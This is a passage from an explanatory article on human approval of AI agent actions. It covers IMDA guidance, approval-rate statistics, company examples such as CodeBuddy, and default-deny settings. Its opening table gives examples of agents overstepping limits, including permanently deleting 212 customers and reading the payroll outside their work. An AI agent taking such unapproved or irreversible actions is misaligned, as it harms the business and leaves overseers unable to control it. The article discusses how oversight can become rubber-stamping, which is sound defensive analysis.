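| Irreversible actions | Deleting data permanently, sending messages, paying | Deleting 212 customers |
| Unusual behaviour | Opening a database outside the agent's work | Reading the payroll |
| Limits set by the user | Purchases above a chosen amount | Any change to the manager's ten largest accounts |

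Much of the advice agrees with the research. IMDA prefers fixed rules in the system to instructions in a prompt, especially for riskier actions, but accepts that a model may work better where the danger is hard to define. It says approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. It also says people should be able to edit a plan as well as accept or reject it, and that the company can require a written reason for high-risk actions.

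IMDA also recommends tracking how often people reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since a low rejection rate or a very fast answer may mean that nobody is reading the requests. But a low rejection rate is ambiguous for the same reason as the 97% approval rate in Claude Code. A company could resolve the ambiguity by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that a careful person would refuse.

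In the guidance, some companies describe their own systems. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, leaves shortlisting and the final choice of a candidate to people. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complex commands in plain language before the user approves them. A user's approval of a shell command can be permanent for that project or command, though CodeBuddy asks again if a later version looks suspicious. Neither description includes how often users catch a mistake.

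IMDA advises companies to deny an action by default if the person who should approve it can't be reached, or if it is a new kind of action that no policy covers. Some of the research systems are less strict on this point. Agentao allows unmarked tools by default, and CUGA's sample policy for bulk email approves the action if no one responds in time. A company that copies either setting should change it first.
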